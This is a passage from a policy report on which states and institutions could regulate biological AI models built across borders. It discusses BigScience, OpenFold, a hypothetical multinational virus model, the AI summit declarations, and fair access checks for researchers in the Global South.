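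The power to enforce is much narrower. The *Lotus* case of 1927 followed a collision at sea between a French and a Turkish steamer that killed eight Turks. The Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French officer whom its police had arrested in Turkey. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, which today usually means the other state's consent. Japan could therefore make publishing the model a crime, but its police couldn't arrest the scientist in Lisbon or wipe the American server. They would have to ask Portugal and the United States for help, or wait for her to visit Japan.

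States can avoid this limit by giving orders to a company on their own territory. In 2017 a US court ordered internet providers and search engines to block Sci-Hub, a site that offers research papers without the publishers' permission, according to the Internet Society's *The Internet and extra territorial application of laws* (2018). The site's founder was outside the United States, and Sci-Hub kept returning under new addresses. An order to a model hub would probably also close the easiest route to a model but leave others open.

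No rule of customary international law decides which state has priority when several have valid claims to jurisdiction. Each state could hold back after weighing the others' interests, but van Benthem and colleagues think this leaves too much to each state's discretion. Ranking the grounds for jurisdiction without being arbitrary would be hard, because the state where someone acted may be the one harmed least. They consider agreed procedures more workable, though governments would still have to negotiate which state handles which cases.

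### BigScience had no legal body

The BigScience collaboration built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in 2021 and 2022. BLOOM isn't a biological model, but its developers described their organisation in unusual detail. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) report in *BigScience* that more than 1,200 people registered and that the organisers could trace a direct contribution from 365 of them. The contributors lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States.

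The participants considered forming a legal entity but decided it would take too long. Staying informal also let people from industry join without much of the employer oversight that a formal consortium would have required. The legal persons involved were therefore the individual contributors, their employers and a few supporting institutions. Hugging Face, then an independent American company with French founders, provided the communication channels and the staff who managed the programme.

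The French state supplied the computing power. GENCI, the public body that provides France's research supercomputers, granted time on Jean Zay, which the national research organisation CNRS operates. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the training data as 498 Hugging Face datasets covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The collaboration published the weights on Hugging Face under a Responsible AI License, which its legal and ethics group had developed to address how other people use the model. Since BigScience was not a legal person, it is unclear who could sue over a breach of the licence.

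France had considerable power over BigScience while the project needed the Jean Zay supercomputer. GENCI could have made computing time conditional on a safety review, and the operators could have stopped the training run. Once the weights were public, French officials could still have given orders to contributors living in France and perhaps to Hugging Face's French office. They had no such authority over a volunteer in Kenya or Indonesia, even though some of her work had run on a French computer.

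### OpenFold has a legal home in California

The OpenFold Consortium, which rebuilt AlphaFold 3, is easier for one government to deal with. It has been a project of the Open Molecular Software Foundation since its launch in June 2022 (OpenFold Consortium's *Academic, Industry Leaders Form OpenFold AI Research Consortium*). The foundation is an American non-profit based in California, so a regulator has an organisation to contact. It also hosts the Rosetta software network, and Rosetta Commons' *the future of rosetta is now* (2024) says the foundation handles staff, legal and accounting matters.

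The scientific work was more dispersed. Laboratories at Columbia University, Lawrence Livermore and Seoul National University led it while remaining part of their own institutions. Consortium members contributed money and computing power, and Amazon's cloud service supplied infrastructure. One member, SandboxAQ, says it carried out large-scale training runs. The training set combined more than 300,000 public experimental structures with over 13 million predicted ones, which the consortium had prepared. The OpenFold Consortium's *OpenFold3 Training Data* records that the consortium manages this data on Amazon's servers under a licence that requires users only to give credit.

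The OpenFold Consortium published the weights on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone who wants them must enter a name, affiliation, job title and purpose. Its *OpenFold3-preview* explains that access is then automatic, so the consortium gets a list of users but cannot use the form to refuse anyone.

American officials could act against the foundation, two of the three leading laboratories and the main hosts. They would have much less power over what others do with the model. Five drug companies are training OpenFold3 on their confidential data through a platform run by Apheris, a Berlin firm, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Germany is the obvious state to regulate that platform. OpenFold3 itself raises little concern, but a more dangerous model could be built and used across borders in the same way.

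### A virus model from seven countries

Suppose a professor in Switzerland leads a project to predict how mutations affect a virus's ability to infect human cells. Laboratories in Germany, Japan and Kenya supply the measurements. The team trains the model on a public supercomputer in Finland. Two volunteers, one in Brazil and one in India, maintain the code and upload the weights to an American-owned hub.

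The table assumes that every state has passed a law requiring a review of such models before release. The Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 allow such laws but don't require them.

| State | What it could forbid | Whom it could act against | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Running the project or approving a release without a review | The professor and her university | Fines, loss of grants, an order not to release |
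| Germany, Japan, Kenya | Sending the measurements abroad without conditions | Their own laboratories | Refusal of permission, penalties |
| Finland | Training the model, or copying the weights off the computer | The computing centre and its users | Suspending the account, holding the files |
| Brazil | Uploading the weights from Brazil | The Brazilian volunteer | Prosecution, an order to remove the files |
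| India | Uploading from India, or by an Indian citizen elsewhere | The Indian volunteer | Prosecution, an order to remove the files |
| United States | Hosting the weights | The hub's owner | An order to remove or restrict the model |

Switzerland is best placed to understand the whole project, because the professor knows what the model is for. A Swiss order would bind her and her university, but the volunteers could ignore it if they already had the weights. Other states would have trouble getting custody of the professor, since Switzerland doesn't extradite its citizens without their consent.

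Foreign rules can still influence Swiss developers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open general-purpose model from Switzerland, comes with a summary of its training data and a document on transparency and copyright, both prepared for the European Union's rules. Switzerland isn't a member, but the EU's AI Act applies to developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU. The virus model would fall outside those duties because it is too specialised.

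Finland could prevent the model from existing, but only for a short time:

training time = training operations ÷ (number of processors × operations per second on each)

A protein model with a billion parameters might need 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. On 64 processors that each perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, training would take about 52 hours. Officials who heard about the run as it started would have about two days to act. They would have more time if the computing centre asked about pathogen data when the team applied to use the machine. Finland is also in the EU, so sending the weights to Zurich could require an export licence if the model counted as listed technology.

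Brazil and India have the most direct power over the upload, although neither leads the project. If both volunteers can log in to the hub account, each state needs the other's help to keep the weights offline, because the Brazilian could take them down under a court order and the Indian could put them back. The other governments might struggle to bring the Brazilian volunteer to trial, because Brazil's constitution forbids the extradition of native-born citizens. If Brazil had no law against the upload, her main risk would be arrest while travelling abroad.

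An American order to the hub would affect users everywhere at once, so it is probably the strongest single remedy. But it would come late, and the First Amendment might prevent it. The export rules wouldn't help, since they exclude published files.

Some important acts have no state clearly in charge. People in four countries might agree on a video call to release the model, with nobody giving an order. Each data supplier might send a harmless set of measurements that becomes worrying only when the team combines it with the others. Germany, Japan and Kenya could each approve their own supplier's data without seeing the combined set.

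Copies create a different gap. If a student in Vietnam fine-tunes the model and posts the new weights, Vietnam has authority over the student, but its officials may not know about the original project or have any law that applies. An anonymous user might share the file directly between computers in many countries, without going through a company. Police anywhere can examine a public copy, and the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to international law in cyberspace, doesn't treat that as an intrusion on the state where the server is, but this view doesn't extend to deleting the copy.

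### The lead institution, the computing centre or the hub?

One solution is to put the main duty on a lead institution. It knows the project's aims, can obtain an assessment before training and has property that a court could seize. But the lead institution is hard to identify. No organisation formally controlled BigScience, and OpenFold3 had three leading laboratories as well as a foundation.

A law could require a team to name a lead institution before it trains a model on pathogen data. Teams might then choose a university in a country with weak rules. Van Benthem and colleagues describe the same temptation with online data, which people can store wherever the law suits them. As a safeguard, the law could require the lead to control the hub account, so that the university named on the form is the one that can publish or withdraw the weights.

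Computing centres are easier to find, and public ones already review applications before granting time. But their staff may know nothing about viruses, and many biological models don't need a centre. At the speed above, one processor could fine-tune ESM-2 on a laboratory's 5,000 protein variants in about 20 minutes. A duty on computing centres would therefore cover large projects like BigScience but not a laboratory with its own workstation.

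A model-hosting hub receives the upload no matter which computer the team used, and it can apply one rule to people from every country. But the company that runs it knows the least about how the team made the model, and may remove harmless files to be safe if it faces fines for mistakes. Teams can also spread a model over several hosts, as the OpenFold Consortium has done.

Dividing the work among the states involved would probably be better than choosing one. The lead institution would have the model assessed, and the computing centre and hub would only check that a valid assessment existed, so neither would have to judge the biology. The check should apply only to models trained on specified pathogen data. Developers could still lie about their data, but a signed false statement would give the lead institution's government a much simpler case than trying to prove who caused a pandemic.

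### Reviews, grants and treaties that cross borders

The virus model would need only one assessment if the other states accepted the Swiss one. Under an OECD system dating from 1981, countries already accept each other's safety test data on chemicals if the laboratory met agreed standards. Brazil and India take part although they aren't OECD members. Each government still makes its own decision about the chemical. States could likewise share the results of model tests without promising to approve the same models.

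Chemical testing had established methods that governments could agree on, while biologists don't yet agree on how to test a virus model for dangerous capabilities. States would also need to trust each other's reviewers with sensitive findings. Developers could favor a lenient reviewer, so other states would need a way to audit it and, if necessary, stop accepting its reviews.

Funders can set conditions across borders without any of these agreements, because they work through contracts. A Swiss funder could require the professor to sign a contract with every partner, including the volunteers, that bars anyone from uploading the weights before a review. If the Finnish centre and the data laboratories' funders set the same condition, the team would have one set of terms from the start. The Brazilian volunteer would then have agreed to the condition herself, although suing her for breaking it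 might cost more than it was worth.

The two real collaborations suggest that a funder has more power when a project has few other backers. BigScience depended on a single public grant of computing time from GENCI, and most participants who answered a later survey were unpaid, so GENCI was the only funder with much influence. OpenFold has several backers. The US government's NSF funds the foundation that hosts it, partly to develop legal and training materials for software projects, which could include a standard form for assessing models. Drug companies also pay, and in return they help set research priorities and get early access to models, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The consortium announced eleven new members in June 2026, including Japan's Daiichi Sankyo (OpenFold Consortium). A project with that many backers might manage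 without a public funder's money if it came with an unwelcome condition.

A treaty could instead require due diligence, meaning that each state must take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from causing serious harm abroad. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. A treaty on biological models could specify the steps each state must take. For example, Finland would have to ask about pathogen data before granting computing time, and Brazil would have to be able to order a resident to take down a file.

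Due diligence is a duty to make an effort, so a state that took reasonable steps wouldn't be in breach just because an attack succeeded. This makes the duty easier to accept but harder to enforce, since each state could say it had relied on the others. Kenya may also be unable to afford steps that are reasonable for Switzerland, so the treaty would need shared reviewers or money to pay for them. Britain and Israel have questioned whether general international law already imposes such a duty in cyberspace. Their doubts are a reason to write the duty into the treaty, but they also suggest that negotiations would be slow.

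### Would overlapping rules discourage collaboration?

Scientists could reasonably object that all these claims would make lawful international work too difficult. If five of the states each required their own $20,000 assessment, the team would pay $100,000, ten times what it cost to train RoseTTAFold. One slow office could also delay everyone. The professor might drop the volunteers in Brazil and India and hire two students in Zurich. That would make the project easier to regulate, but the volunteers would lose the experience and credit.

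BigScience provides some evidence for this concern. Akiki and colleagues thought that requiring industry participants to get formal approval from their managers might have damaged enthusiasm for the project. Those participants would have needed only one extra permission, from an employer who already knew them. A volunteer who needed clearance from several foreign governments would probably give up sooner.

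The objection is strongest against broad rules. Most international teams build models that pose little danger, and a duty limited to specified pathogen data would not apply to them. Some delay is easier to justify for the remaining few, and mutual recognition could reduce five assessments to one. Scientists who share patients' data or biological samples across borders already have to follow several countries' laws, though they usually have a university office to help them.

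States that recognise each other's reviews could also promise not to prosecute a contributor who relied on one in good faith. An Indian volunteer could then fix a bug in a virus model without worrying about being prosecuted when travelling to a conference in Helsinki.

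## What about developers in countries outside the AI summits?

Developers in countries outside the AI summits have much the same international duties as developers elsewhere, because the summits have produced only voluntary statements. The treaty ban on biological weapons covers nearly all of them. The main things they lack are influence over the rules that summit countries write and help from the government specialists who test AI models.

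### Who signed what

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined them a year later. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In Paris, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the statement, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

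The New Delhi summit's declaration drew the most support. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development as supporters. Costa Rica and Guatemala also joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

A much smaller group runs the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the ten countries and the EU that backed the idea. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Kenya was the only African member, and no members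 were from Latin America or South Asia.

The table compares these lists with the six countries that Epoch AI identifies as the main producers of biological AI models: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

| Statement or body | Who is on the list | Main producers not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU at first | None |
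| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | China, Switzerland |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN fund | None |
| Institute network at its launch, 2024 | 9 countries and the EU | China, Switzerland, and Germany except through the EU |

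A country can be missing from a summit statement for several reasons. The United States and Britain attended the Paris summit but refused to sign its statement. A British spokesperson complained that it offered too little of practical use on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. China reportedly attended the ministers' session in Seoul but isn't among the signatories in the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

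Other governments attend without endorsing and never explain why. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly 30 of them didn't endorse the result. Some may only have needed more time, since three endorsements arrived in the days after the summit. Attendance figures can also overstate how many governments took part. The Paris summit had participants from more than 100 countries, but these included companies and academics, so a country might have been counted without sending a government official.

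Together, the four summits' lists contain 97 countries, which leaves about half of the UN's 193 members on none of them.

### What the outsiders missed

The summit declarations express what governments intend and do not bind laboratories. Researchers in countries that signed them therefore have no more legal duties as a result than researchers in countries that did not.

The Bletchley text came closest to covering biological models. Its definition of frontier AI included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", if those capabilities matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models. It also named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. A leading model for predicting how viruses spread could plausibly have counted as frontier AI. Six months later, the companies' commitments in Seoul covered only general-purpose models.

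The New Delhi Declaration has the most endorsers and the least discussion of danger. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. The declaration doesn't mention biological weapons, and its security passage supports voluntary, industry-led measures. Most of the text concerns wider access to AI, which probably helps explain why so many governments endorsed it.

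Being outside the institute network matters more in practice. A university group in a member country can ask a national institute for advice, though the institute may be too busy testing chatbots to help. A group elsewhere may have no government specialist to ask. China has its own experts, but it can't easily share test methods with the network's members, even though Chinese developers build a large share of biological AI models.

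### Four places on none of the lists

Argentina, Pakistan, Taiwan and Vietnam all produce biological AI models but appear on none of the summit lists.

A group at the sinc(i) institute in Santa Fe, Argentina, built sincFold, which predicts how an RNA molecule folds. Researchers in Pakistan developed ISLAND, which estimates how tightly two proteins bind. Scientists at Yuan Ze University in Taiwan have used protein language models to recognise proteins that carry ions across cell membranes. The AI centre of FPT, a Vietnamese software company, worked with a researcher at an American university on a model that proposes small molecules to fit a chosen protein. These are ordinary tools for basic biology and drug discovery, and none specialises in pathogens.

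Their absence from the lists is a poor guide to how seriously these places take biosecurity. Pakistan joined China in submitting the Tianjin guidelines for scientists to the Biological Weapons Convention. Argentina belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls on pathogens and laboratory equipment. Vietnam passed a general law on AI in December 2025. Taiwan had little choice about the summits, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and hosts rarely invite it.

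Outsiders also know less about these countries than about the leading ones. Manlangit and colleagues began their review of national rules with the United States and Britain, partly because they could read the laws in English. Epoch AI also used English search terms, so its database probably misses some work published in other languages. If a country has no known safeguards, that may just be because nobody has looked for them.

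### Forums with wider membership

Nearly 190 states belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, including Argentina, Pakistan and Vietnam. Taiwan's government ratified it in 1973, but Beijing now holds China's seat. Israel never joined the Convention, and Egypt signed but didn't ratify it, although both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

Of these forums, only the Convention could easily extend a duty to individual researchers, because Article IV already requires its members to control what people do on their territory. At their next review conference, due by the end of 2027, members could agree that prevention includes reviewing certain models before release. Each state would then have to write this into its own law, so Vietnam's legislature would impose the duty on a researcher in Hanoi, as Switzerland's would on one in Zurich.

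Agreement would be difficult because members decide by consensus. A working group has spent several years discussing a body to review new science and another to promote peaceful cooperation, and it nearly agreed on both in December 2024. The Convention also has no inspectors, and its support unit has only a few staff.

The UN's two newer bodies on AI can inform and discuss, but they cannot impose duties on states or laboratories. Signatories of the Paris statement had reaffirmed their commitment to both before the General Assembly created them in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American opposition. They summarise evidence each year without prescribing policy, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member, and the Assembly scheduled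 its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The panel could still be useful here if it decides to study biological models. Most assessments of these models come from American and British organisations, and the government of Argentina or Pakistan may be more willing to act on a finding from experts it helped to appoint.

### What Article X promises

Many developing countries see the Convention as a bargain in which they gave up biological weapons in return for Article X, which promises "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. The article also says members should avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. Governments have argued for decades over whether export controls on pathogens and equipment break that promise.

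Restricted AI models could easily become part of the same argument. Suppose a vaccine researcher in Pakistan asks an American laboratory for the weights of a virus model and gets no reply, while a colleague at Oxford receives them in a week. Pakistan's government could say that the United States is withholding technology it promised to share.

The American government could reasonably answer that Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to help anyone make biological weapons, and that a supplier can't honour that duty without some idea of who is asking. Article X covers only peaceful purposes, so checking the purpose is consistent with it. Article X also binds only governments, so the laboratory itself has no duty under it to the developer.

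Article X makes unequal treatment harder to defend, though it doesn't give researchers a right to download a model. A country that wants other countries to accept controls on AI models will have to show that scientists in those countries can meet the conditions.

### How an honest applicant fails a check

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer, poorer or unconventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted more flexible criteria for this reason.

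A virologist at a three-year-old institute in Vietnam might use a free email account because its server often fails. The institute's website may be out of date and in Vietnamese. She may have published mostly in local journals and rarely go to foreign conferences because of the cost and the visas. If her salary pays for her research, she has no grant letter to show. An automated check would probably reject her, though none of this makes her more dangerous than a professor at Stanford.

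NTI's framework would give her a chance, since it lets a reviewer accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing. But someone needs time to read her explanation, and a small laboratory with a hundred requests waiting may approve only the names it recognises.

This unfairness can be hard to see in a platform's overall results:

wrongful refusals = honest applicants × share of them wrongly refused

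Suppose 900 honest applicants come from well-known institutions and the platform wrongly refuses 2% of them, or 18 people. Another 100 come from little-known ones, and it wrongly refuses 20%, or 20 people. The overall error rate is only 3.8%, but more than half of the wrongful refusals fall on a tenth of the applicants. These numbers are invented, but they show why a platform should publish refusal rates by country and type of institution, and offer a quick appeal.

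### Does hosted access reach more people?

Open models avoid this problem, since the virologist can download ESM-2 without asking anyone. If the richer organisations that give such models away restricted them, the laboratories with the fewest alternatives would suffer most.

Carter and Butchello reply that a hosted service can help people who lack the computing power or skill to run a downloaded model. Several of their interviewees cited Galaxy, a free platform where biologists analyse data through a web browser. On this view, a well-run service with light checks could reach more scientists in poor countries than a downloadable model.

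How convincing this is depends on the size of the model. As a rough guide, a model needs at least this much memory:

memory ≈ number of parameters × 2 bytes

Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters, needs about 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card has. Few laboratories anywhere can run it themselves, so hosting would help most of them. The 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2 needs only about 1.3 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. Hosting it would help people who can't program, but scientists who can program would gain little and would depend on an internet connection and someone else's server.

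She may also have good reasons not to trust the host, which can see the sequences she sends. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. She might have a similar worry about sending measurements from a local outbreak. American sanctions could also prevent an American host from serving scientists in Iran or Cuba, although both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration alongside the United States.

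### What participants in Nairobi asked for

CEPI, the vaccine funder, discussed the subject with scientists and health officials in Africa while planning its own platform of hosted AI tools. It held a workshop in Nairobi with the World Health Organization's African office on 3 and 4 March 2026. Carter and Olsen report that participants wanted decisions about which users to trust and which institutions are legitimate to take account of local circumstances and respect equitable access. They also wanted the bodies overseeing those decisions to be representative, transparent and trusted.

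Carter and Olsen don't mention anyone objecting in principle to hosting or user checks, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of managed access. But both of them work with CEPI, and their account is only a few sentences long and describes no disagreements, so it can't show what African scientists in general think.

The participants' conditions mostly concern who makes the decisions, and reaching more people through hosting doesn't change that. A free, fast service could double the number of African users and still leave all the decisions to people in London or Washington. If the host turned down a laboratory in Kampala, nobody from the region could reverse the decision.

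CEPI's plan to set clear criteria in advance is hard to reconcile with decisions that depend on context. Fixed criteria protect applicants from favouritism, but they work best for people with standard paperwork. Giving reviewers discretion helps applicants like the virologist with the unreliable email server, though it also lets reviewers act on prejudice.

A platform could combine the two by requiring every applicant to show who they are, where they work and why they want the tool, while accepting different evidence in different countries. A university email might be enough to prove where someone works in one country, and a letter from the national academy of sciences or the health ministry might be enough in another. A panel with members from each region could decide which evidence to accept and hear appeals.

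### What would make taking part worthwhile?

A laboratory in a country outside the AI summits has little reason to submit its model for review if all it can get is a delay. Offering something useful with the review would give it more reason to take part.

Free assessment and hosting are the obvious offers, and they needn't cost much. Suppose laboratories in countries without an AI institute produce ten models a year that deserve a close look. Assessing them would cost $200,000, at a guess of $20,000 each. Renting a graphics processor for each model would add about $175,000 a year. The total, $375,000, is well under 1% of the public money Britain has promised its new AI Biosecurity Lab, though staff to check users and answer their questions would cost extra.

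Access to other people's models might be a stronger attraction. For example, a laboratory that had its own virus model reviewed could get faster approval to use restricted models from elsewhere. That would put Article X into practice and reward careful groups in Vietnam or Argentina with tools they couldn't build themselves.

Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for several things that would also help these developers, including standard licences, public guides to rating a model's risk, and tools for checking users in different settings. Translating these into Spanish, Vietnamese or Swahili would cost much less than writing them.

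The summits have already produced some initiatives that could host this work. The New Delhi Declaration recognises a Trusted AI Commons, which collects technical tools and benchmarks, and takes note of a network of institutions that use AI in science. Endorsers of the Paris statement launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects with computing power, audits and training. All three are voluntary and none has a stated role in biosecurity, but giving them one would be easier than negotiating a new organisation. To reach the people who need help most, they would have to admit laboratories whose governments endorsed none of the summit statements.

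Some developers will hesitate to send an unpublished model to a foreign reviewer, who might work for a competitor or share the findings with an intelligence agency. Letting developers choose among reviewers in several regions, all bound by confidentiality agreements, would reduce that worry. The reviewers would also have to be quick, because a laboratory that doesn't want to wait can upload its model's weights to Hugging Face within hours.
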